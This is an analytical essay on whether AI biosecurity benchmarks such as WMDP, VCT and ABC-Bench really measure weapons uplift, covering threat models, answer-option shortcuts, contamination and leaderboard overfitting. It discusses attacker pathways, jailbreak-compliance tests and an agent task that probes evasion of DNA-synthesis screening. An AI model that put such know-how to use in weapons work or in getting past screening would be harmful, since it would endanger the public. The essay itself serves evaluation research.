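Leaving out these steps can also make a benchmark understate the risk. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made a nerve agent and killed 14 people with it in Tokyo in 1995, but it might have killed hundreds. David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where and how to release it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the same outlet that the operational side of such weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side. Planning and logistics involve a lot of reading and reasoning, which language models can help with, so a test limited to biology could miss some of the most useful help a model gives.

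### Repeated physical testing

Ho and Berg quote another sceptic, Norwood, who accepts that AI could help at the design stage but calls the transition to the physical world "a significant pinch point", because designs need repeated physical testing. The history of weapons programmes supports this. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, both the American and the Soviet programmes at times faced contamination they could not overcome and agents that failed partway through development.

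A troubleshooting question supplies observations that an attacker would have to produce and recognise as important, and it usually stops after one round of troubleshooting. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes a more demanding check, in which SecureBio verifies AI-written protocols in real laboratories. This shows whether a protocol works, but if trained staff carry it out, it doesn't show whether a novice could.

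A report from Harvard's Belfer Center answers that AI tools can reduce the number of iterations needed, along with the time, cost and expertise. Even a modest reduction could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each round of testing has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, and that an attacker can afford five rounds. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

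If better advice raises the chance in each round to 10%, this becomes

1 − 0.90⁵ ≈ 41%

An attacker who can't run the tests at all gains nothing from the same advice. At best, a benchmark score indicates how much the advice has improved.

### Which attacker the score is about

The value of a model's help depends on what the user already has. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants stressed diffusion, the spread of existing capabilities to more people, and others stressed amplification, an increase in what sophisticated groups can do. Company policies reflect both concerns. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds similar to Anthropic's for helping people who have basic training, and that OpenAI also had one for helping experts.

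The table shows how the same model, with the same benchmark score, could affect three users differently. All the numbers are illustrative. "Everything else" covers manual skill, equipment, testing and escaping detection, and the table follows the sceptics' assumption that the model doesn't help with any of it.

| User | Chance of solving the technical problems, without and with the model | Chance of managing everything else | Overall chance, without and with the model |
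| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 5%, 60% | 0.1% | 0.005%, 0.06% |
| Trained biologist with a laboratory | 30%, 60% | 20% | 6%, 12% |
| Funded group with its own specialists | 80%, 85% | 50% | 40%, 42.5% |

The model multiplies the novice's chance of success by 12 and the biologist's by only 2, but the biologist's chance rises by six percentage points and the novice's by about a twentieth of a point. The funded group gains less than the biologist because it already had most of what the model offers. That reasoning would not apply to a model that could help the group create something new.

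Numbers of people complicate this. If a hundred novices made an attempt for every biologist who did, the expected number of extra successes would be nearly the same in both groups. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, argue for attention to low-skill attackers on roughly these grounds. They consider such people more likely to attempt an attack, more likely to benefit from a model, and still able to do substantial harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that experts disagree a great deal about how seriously to take lone attackers. The argument for watching trained users is about timing. They can put a model's help to use sooner, so a developer who waits for novices to succeed may get its warning late. (In a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, access to models did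 not significantly raise the share who finished the core work.)

Much of the disagreement about novices is about the 0.1% figure for practical work. If a model could also coach a novice through that work and raise the figure to 1%, the novice's overall chance of success would be 0.6%, ten times what the table gives. A troubleshooting benchmark can't establish whether a model's coaching has this effect.

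Developers could at least state which user they have in mind and what they assume about that user, so that readers can dispute the assumptions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, offers sample wording. Its example describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and explicitly assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups.

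### A benchmark built from a threat model

Ackerman and colleagues designed the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which covers bacterial weapons, to address some of these objections. They argue that existing benchmarks use scattered questions, ignore differences between attackers, and omit steps that aren't strictly biological, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. When questions are scattered, a total score can mislead. A model that fails 75% of them might still be dangerous if the 25% it answers amount to fairly complete instructions for one task.

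The team therefore derived its questions from what an attacker would have to do. Ten biosecurity experts helped divide the process into nine categories, from the decision to seek a weapon to operational security, and then into 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task. The non-experts were included to imitate attackers with little skill. The two groups wrote 2,991 questions, which the team cut to 1,361.

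These questions were the basis for the prompts given to models. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected over 7,000 candidate prompts and reduced them to 1,010. The team removed duplicates and poor-quality items, and checked that an ordinary web search would not easily answer the rest. A good answer from a model is therefore some evidence of uplift over the internet, although nobody measured that uplift by comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

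Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the benchmark on one unnamed, openly available model. Fifteen experts rated its written answers. About 88% of the answers reached the lower of two cutoffs for accuracy, but only 42% reached it for completeness and 18% for the hazard they would pose if public. Only 10% reached the lower cutoff on all three measures, and 1% reached the higher one. A benchmark that scored accuracy alone would have made this model look far more dangerous. The team judged the risk relatively low and gave the model an overall grade of B+ by the lower cutoff.

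The grade is less reliable than the ratings behind it. One of the measures it averages is an upper bound, the share of answers that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete. The paper reports that share as 47.6% overall but 76% to 94% in each of the nine categories, and these figures can't all be right. If the category figures are correct, the overall grade is too favorable.

The scoring formula also counts an answer as riskier when users are more likely to accept it, which can be a problem if the answer contains errors. The experts' estimates of how likely a general user would be to accept each answer averaged 81 out of 100. But the average accuracy was 7.3 on a scale where 6 means at least one significant error and 8 means only minor ones. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that novices can't spot such errors, a novice who accepts a flawed answer may fail, while a trained biologist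 might correct it and continue.

The framework has the precise threat model that benchmarks are criticized for lacking, and it covers operational steps that most biology tests leave out. It accounts for the attacker's skill only in part, because the pilot breaks its results down by type of activity and not by type of attacker. For manual skill, access to equipment and repeated testing, it provides only experts' opinions of written answers. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that they had to reason from past cases because nobody on the team has planned or carried out a biological attack. They want evaluators to combine the benchmark with exercises in which people play the attacker, and they leave AI agents for later work. *ABC-Bench* does test agents, and it too recommends matching a benchmark's tasks to the steps of a pathway to harm and comparing results with a precisely specified human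 baseline.

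## Whether the questions measure hazardous skill

A model can correctly answer a question about a hazardous subject without having a hazardous skill. It may recall a textbook fact that is of little use in the lab, or infer the intended answer from the wording of the options. These are problems of construct validity, and researchers can check for them using only the questions and the models' answers.

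### What a correct answer requires

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four options each. Experts wrote them on six topics, including dual-use virology and modified viruses that carry genes into cells. A correct answer mostly requires recall. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because WMDP's creators designed it for research on unlearning. A quiz suits that purpose, since the researcher mainly wants to know whether the model still has the information.

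ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench (Rodriques, 2024), which has 2,457 questions in eight categories. The question writers introduced errors into published laboratory protocols, and the model has to spot them. That takes more than recall, because the model has to see that a step would not work. But Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, in which case the test measures a skill the attacker doesn't need.

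Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real danger than LAB-Bench or WMDP because its questions about failed experiments cover problems that can't be solved by looking things up. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and WMDP on hazardous textbook knowledge, whereas VCT tests practical knowledge that someone working with animal viruses would use. Their ranking seems right as a judgement about which questions most resemble that work.

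LAB-Bench can be largely saturated as a whole while ProtocolQA, one of its more practical parts, is not. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. Over that period, the best score on the text-only version of VCT more than quadrupled, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. The best models also beat the reported expert scores on one part of LAB-Bench, but Justen did not find this for ProtocolQA. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from early 2026, scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, against an expert baseline of 54%.

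VCT's percentages also need some interpretation. SecureBio uses two formats for its question-and-answer tests. In one, graders mark a written answer against a rubric. In the other, the model has to select every correct answer from a list, so a single misjudged statement costs it the question. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has five statements and that a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

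0.74⁵ ≈ 22%

which is about what the virologists scored on VCT. A test-taker who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time gets

0.90⁵ ≈ 59%

which is close to the 0.58 of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. On these assumptions, a score more than two and a half times the experts' comes from a lead of 16 percentage points on each statement. That is still a large lead, but it's a less startling one. The format does have the advantage that blind guessing rarely works, since five statements allow 32 different selections.

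### Answering without the question

Guessing works much better on WMDP, where always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) when they were checking whether WMDP could show if filtering biology text out of a model's training data keeps the model from learning hazardous knowledge.

A simple model shows how much the longest-option trick matters. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate g. Then

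score = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 72.4%. If its guesses succeed 25% of the time, it knows about 63% of the answers. If they succeed 46% of the time, it knows about 49%. (The calculation assumes that the trick works equally well on the questions the model knows and the ones it doesn't, which nobody has shown.)

To find the questions with such giveaways, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models only the answer options. The models chose correctly 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. All three were right on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the set. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about 14% of the set, or roughly 180 questions, so the models were evidently using many of the same cues. For example, in a question about an enzyme's role in influenza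 virus replication, the correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four.

The models might instead have remembered the answers from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 70B partly to guard against this, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024. Llama scored highest of the three models, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the result.

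O'Brien and colleagues then made two stricter versions of the test. The first drops the 405 shortcut questions and keeps the other 868. The second hides the options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. The model therefore can't compare the options, but it doesn't have to write its own answer either. This version drops 197 questions that made no sense without visible options and keeps the other 1,076. The table gives some of the results.

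| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions only | Shortcut questions removed | Options hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model, unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

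Every model does worse on the stricter versions, and Llama's score falls by 26 points when the answer options are hidden. The models' ranking also changes. Gemma leads O'Brien and colleagues' own model by eight points on the full test but is level with it when the options are hidden, and Tulu overtakes Llama. This matters even for modest uses of WMDP, such as inferring that a new model knows no more than existing ones, because that inference depends on the ranking. However, all of these models are small, and the leading models may lose less.

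The drops in score also overstate how much of the original score came from shortcuts. Questions that three models can answer from the options alone are probably easier than average, so removing them would lower the scores even if no model had used a shortcut. And when the options are hidden, a model that knows a fact may score worse because it finds the benchmark's exact wording improbable.

Filtering biology text out of the training data lowered the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points, from 73.3% to 49.1%, but lowered the score on the remaining questions by less than nine, from 43.2% to 34.7%. If the shortcut questions tested only skill at multiple choice, the filtering should hardly have affected their score. One explanation is that a model with some knowledge of biology can often recognise the one true statement among four even without seeing the question, in which case the "shortcut"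 is partly knowledge. Another is that training on biology text teaches a model how correct statements in the field tend to sound.

A failed experiment in the same paper gives the second explanation some support. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected this to reduce the models' correct knowledge, but the scores often rose. False text can't teach a model correct facts if the rewriting is done properly, so they suspect the training made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the questions. Familiarity with the multiple-choice format seems to matter less. When they trained two models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, scores on the 868 harder questions rose by only about two points.

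Even a perfect measure of what a model knows would leave out what it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions with Claude's help and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did well, although their training had kept them from learning the material. A low WMDP score is therefore less reassuring for a model that can search the web than for one that can't. (O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model's contribution would probably be limited in such cases.)

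### Which questions still separate the models

A total score treats every question alike, including those that every recent model gets right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the properties of each question separately. In its three-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a given question correctly is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

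Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale constructed from all the answers. The question's guessing rate, c, is the chance of success for a model with very little ability, which is 0.25 for a four-option question without giveaways. Its difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model's chance of success is halfway between c and 1. Its discrimination, a, measures how steeply the chance of success rises around that point.

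A hypothetical example shows why some questions stop being informative. An older model has an ability of 1, a newer one has an ability of 2, and a = 1 for every question.

| Question | Difficulty (b) | Guessing rate (c) | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | −3 | 0.25 | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Hard | 2 | 0.25 | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| Hard, with a giveaway | 2 | 0.90 | 92.7% | 95.0% |

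The two models' scores differ by 17 points on the hard question and by less than a point on the easy one. The third question covers equally difficult material to the hard one, but its options give away the answer, so it is nearly as useless as the easy question for telling the models apart. An evaluator who looked only at the share of correct answers might classify the third question as easy and miss the flaw.

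In August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the RAND Corporation applied this kind of analysis to dual-use biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, to learn what the data show about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of harder tasks still separates the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks of a kind that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

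A benchmark's total score understates recent progress if all current models already answer many of the same questions correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and every current model answers the same 70 correctly. A model that goes from 10 to 20 correct answers on the remaining 30 has doubled its score on the questions that still distinguish between models, but its total has only gone from 80% to 90%. Because the total looks close to its ceiling, a developer might reasonably but wrongly conclude that models are improving little.

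The connection to risk is the weakest part of this argument. Ellison and colleagues combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks, and they describe the relevance of the difficult tasks as "theorized". Item response theory can't establish that relevance because it uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. A question may be difficult because it tests the step at which weapons programmes fail, or because it asks about an obscure detail that no attacker needs. The method also can't identify the ability it measures. Whatever makes models succeed on the same questions could be knowledge of virology, general reasoning or, as O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest, skill at reading the answer options.

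### Hazardous skill or general ability

If hazardous-knowledge scores only track general ability, they add little to what a developer already knows from ordinary benchmarks. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, showed that apparent progress on safety benchmarks can reflect progress in general capability, so a developer might present a general improvement as a gain in safety.

Comparing released models doesn't show whether WMDP measures anything more specific than general ability, because larger models usually know more about everything. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, since they changed the biology in the training data but kept the model's design and the amount of training the same. With the weaker of their two filters, the score on the 868 harder WMDP questions fell from about 43% to 34%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects,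 fell only from 45.7% to 44.7%. WMDP therefore measures something more specific than general ability or skill at multiple choice. The experiment doesn't establish that this something is hazardous, because the filter's keywords came from papers WMDP's creators had collected as examples of what a model should unlearn, and so reflect their view of which knowledge is dangerous.

Agent-safety benchmarks have a similar problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four of these benchmarks, including AgentHarm. It measured general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and examined what the safety scores reflected beyond that knowledge.

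On R-Judge, which asks a model to say whether the recorded actions of an agent are unsafe, the answer depends on how one calculates the score. The benchmark's main measure is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every R-Judge record "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 52.7%, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 ≈ 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 also rose with MMLU scores (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means no relationship), but the share of harmless records that a model correctly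 passed hardly did (0.16). Both measures come from the same answers, so R-Judge can look like a test of general ability or nearly unrelated to it, depending on which measure is reported.

AgentHarm had the strongest correlation with another safety measure. Wang and colleagues compared it with a separate test of whether models comply with forbidden requests under jailbreaks. They ranked the models on both tests, removed the part of each ranking that general knowledge could predict, and correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, which is good evidence that AgentHarm measures something beyond the knowledge tested by MMLU and GPQA. But both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement supports them as measures of compliance and doesn't show that either one measures safety in general. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.17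 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues recalculated it with different selections of model developers.

The study's own results show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge measures appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model selections from the same 18 produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Showing that a benchmark predicts uplift will therefore require results from many models, and laboratory trials have tested only a few.

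MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, not the ability to plan or use tools. In Wang and colleagues' version of AgentHarm, a model's safety score is 1 minus the share of the harmful task's steps that it completed, so refusing a task and failing at it both raise the score. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models, 0.89. It is one of the weaker models in the group (30% on GPQA), and on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. It may have refused most of the AgentHarm tasks or failed at them, and controlling for general knowledge can't fully separate the two.

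Averaging different kinds of question can also confuse safety with general reasoning. The research institute Ai2 developed a method related to item response theory that estimates which of several abilities each question depends on. One example is WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should answer. Success on the harmful requests was more closely associated with safety, and success on the harmless ones with general reasoning. A single average over both would make a model that had improved at reasoning look safer.

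### How common these weaknesses are

WMDP and R-Judge are not unusual. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 32.4% compared models with people, and only 31.2% compared them with a more realistic setting. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

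The review covers papers up to 2024 on all kinds of ability, so it gives a base rate for the field but provides little evidence about any particular biology test. VCT does rather well by the review's standards because it has a human baseline and questions drawn from practice.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those justify the distinction properly. Ignoring severity is a particular problem when measuring hazardous knowledge. WMDP's score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a fact about the history of weapons programmes counts as much as one that would help somebody build a weapon.

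### Tests closer to laboratory work

Better multiple-choice questions would fix some of these problems, but a test can also avoid them by asking the model to produce something that either works or doesn't. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes three such tasks, which make up ABC-Bench. In one, the agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. The third tests whether it could get a design past the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. A program scores the results, and the agent has no answer options to search for clues.

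SecureBio compared the agents with biologists who had PhDs, at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years of coding experience. Every model beat the median expert on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task in every run, and so did Claude Opus 4.6 on fragment design. The models did worse on the third task, for which there is little published guidance.

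The comparison with experts somewhat overstates the models' advantage. All three tasks involve programming, and SecureBio found that the biologists fell behind most consistently in coding. The biologists also varied in motivation, whereas a real attacker might be more determined than a paid volunteer, or might bring in a programmer. SecureBio therefore suggests that the third task, where people were most competitive, may be the most relevant to biosecurity. If that's right, the two tasks with perfect scores are the least useful for judging the danger, and averaging all three would be misleading in the same way as an average WMDP score.

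SecureBio also checked whether a high score on the robot task carried over to a physical robot. A human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a laboratory kit, the positions of the materials and photographs of the robot. The model wrote the code, the assistant passed back any error messages, and the model corrected its mistakes. Nobody changed the code once it ran without errors. Sequencing confirmed that the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

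This is stronger evidence of validity than any available for WMDP, because SecureBio compared the test with a physical outcome. But three runs with one model can't show how well scores predict success. That would require testing weaker models too, to see whether those with lower scores fail more often in the laboratory. The check also covered only one task, and the assistant did the part of the work that a novice might get wrong. SecureBio says ABC-Bench covers "a narrow slice" of what an attacker would need to do.

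Other new tests move towards realistic research without concentrating on hazards. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) argues that biologists' work rarely looks like a question with a single factual answer, since they have to interpret incomplete evidence, reconcile conflicting results and decide what to do next. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, therefore presents 750 tasks written by experts. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) goes further with a single laboratory procedure, reporting that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard DNA-copying method 79 times as efficient.

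These results are better evidence than WMDP scores of whether a model is useful to a working scientist. They are less specific to misuse, because a model could be excellent at evaluating drug candidates and of no particular help with a pathogen. WMDP's questions were chosen for their closeness to hazardous topics, but answering them requires little practical work. ABC-Bench has some of the strengths of both but covers only three steps.

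## Whether scores hold up on held-out questions and under repeated use

A question can test the right skill and still produce a misleading score if the model has already seen the answer or the developer has used the question too many times. Both problems become more likely the longer a benchmark stays in use.

### How scores become inflated

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of internet text, which includes public benchmarks. Developers commonly remove documents that share long strings of words with a test, but this can miss a forum post that discusses a question in different words.

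Selection can inflate a score even if the model has never seen the questions. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model, tests them all and reports the highest score. The version with that score was probably lucky on these particular questions and would probably do worse on new ones.

Training toward the test is harder to judge. A developer looks at the scores, changes the training data or the prompts, tests again and keeps whatever helped. Some of the gain may be real, because a model that fails virology questions and then trains on virology textbooks knows more virology. Only the part of the gain that doesn't carry over to fresh questions is adaptive overfitting.

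Selection is the easiest of these to put a number on. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, start from a standard result. Treat a test's n questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, and call the share of the whole pool that a model would answer correctly its true score. If the developer fixes a model before seeing any results, the chance that its measured score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k such models, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

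ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

Subtracting WMDP's 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions from its total of 3,668 leaves 408 chemistry questions. With δ = 0.05, the chemistry score could be off by up to 6.7 percentage points for one model and 11.4 points for the worst of a thousand. The table compares these errors with those for a smaller and a larger test.

| Test | Questions | One model | 100 models | 1,000 models |
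| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | 40 | 21.5 points | 32.2 points | 36.4 points |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 6.7 points | 10.1 points | 11.4 points |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 3.8 points | 5.7 points | 6.5 points |

Testing a thousand models instead of one on the chemistry questions adds less than five points to the margin of error, because the number of models enters the formula only through a logarithm. The number of questions matters much more. These margins are cautious (the usual 95% margin for a single model that gets half of 408 questions right is about 4.9 points), but they assume that the questions are a random sample, which isn't quite true of any expert-written benchmark.

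### Why feedback is worse

The formula works only if the developer chooses all k models before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt show how badly it can fail otherwise, using an attacker who knows nothing about the subject.

On a test of 400 yes/no questions, an attacker fills in 100 answer sheets by flipping coins, submits them all and sees each score. The scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The attacker keeps the sheets that scored above half and reverses every answer on those that scored below half, so a score of 48% becomes 52%. The attacker then answers each question with the majority answer from the 100 sheets.

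After the reversals, the average sheet agrees with the answer key on about 52% of the questions. This is a tiny advantage, but it adds up over 100 sheets. On a given question, about 52 of the 100 votes will be correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the chance that the majority is right is roughly

Φ(2/5) ≈ 66%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker therefore scores about 66% on the test. On 400 fresh questions the same method of combining coin flips gets 50%, because the scores contained no information about those questions. (Blum and Hardt's own attack discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 61% here.)

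Picking the best of the 100 original sheets, instead of combining them, would typically give a score of only about 56%. The formula allows an error of about 10 points for 101 models fixed in advance, but the combined sheet's score is off by 16 points. The formula's assumption fails because the attacker used the first 100 scores to construct the last entry. With this kind of feedback, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), and 400 coin-flip sheets would be enough to score about 79%.

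Even an honest analyst can overestimate a model's accuracy by reusing a holdout, a set of data reserved for checking results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so the attributes could not predict the label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, used the holdout to confirm each correlation, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout, but its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each attribute against the holdout was sensible, but the analyst then needed a different holdout to test the classifier.

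In practice, repeated use often causes much less overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality and found little overfitting. They suggest that people overfit little when they use a leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best, because they learn little from it. An AI developer who looks at a benchmark score a few times before a release is probably in a similar position, but one who uses the score to choose among hundreds of mixtures of training data is closer to Dwork and colleagues' analyst.

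### Limiting what a score gives away

Both papers propose limiting what people learn from each test. Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout method, gives the analyst only indirect access to the reserved data. The analyst submits a measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both the training data and the holdout. If the results are close, the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the holdout figure is similar. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering after a fixed number of these larger differences.

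On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. A benchmark's maintainer could use the same idea by publishing half the questions and telling developers only whether their score on the private half roughly matches their score on the public half. However, Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 4 points with 10,000 records. If each half of a benchmark has 200 questions, chance alone will often produce a larger gap, so the threshold would have to be much higher.

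Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for leaderboards. It reports a new score only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Only a handful of coin-flip sheets then reveal any information, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach. When Blum and Hardt tried a version of their attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased and the Ladder only slightly so.

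The Ladder also has weaknesses. Entrants can get around it by opening a new account for every submission, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). The paper also calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take about a million test items. The number of items needed grows with the inverse cube of the error, so with 400 questions the-smallest error that could be guaranteed is about 14 points, ignoring constants. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who adds features to a statistical model one at a time, keeping each one that makes the reported score jump. The model can strongly overfit the leaderboard even when every feature is related to the answers purely by chance.

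A more basic problem with using the Ladder for safety tests is that it keeps an accurate record of only the best result so far, while someone judging danger needs a score for every model, including one that does worse than its predecessor. It seems simpler and more useful for an outside evaluator to run a private test once per release, after the developer has finished training, and give no feedback on individual questions. Kaggle similarly decides its final rankings on data for which contestants received no scores during the competition.

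### New questions for old tests

The most direct way to measure overfitting is to write a new version of a test and see how far scores fall. Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled images. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed their example with GSM8k, a widely used set of school maths problems. Their new version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model.

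A fall in scores means little if the new questions are harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether they were in several ways. They asked people to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, and people succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, which suggests the new test was slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k's release did about equally well on both.

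Some models still scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, and so did several obscure models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Memorisation therefore probably explains part of the drop, but much of it could have other causes, such as training on material that resembles the test.

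The broad ranking of models held up better than the scores. Mistral's models were still among the strongest open models, and Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, still solved over half the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. But if one model's score fell by 8 points and another's didn't fall, the first would lose any lead smaller than 8 points. A developer's inference that its model is no more capable than existing ones is therefore less reliable when the scores are close.

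The leading models showed almost no overfitting. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the models' developers had been more careful about contamination, or whether the models could solve new problems of this difficulty even if they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have protected only that model from contamination.

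This is less reassuring for tests of hazardous knowledge. A model can solve a new arithmetic problem by reasoning, but it can't work out an obscure fact about a virus that way. Memorised answers could therefore inflate even a leading model's score on a recall test such as WMDP. Questions about failed experiments require more reasoning, so memorisation may inflate those scores less.

### The SWE-bench audits

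SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix, provides more recent evidence. OpenAI tracked progress on such tasks as part of its framework for dangerous capabilities, although the benchmark doesn't test hazardous knowledge. Programs grade each fix by running tests the model can't see. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and throw out the flawed ones.

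OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Most of the flawed problems had hidden tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features the task never mentioned. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark, though the audit did not cover problems that o3 solved consistently. If none of those 82 were solvable, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

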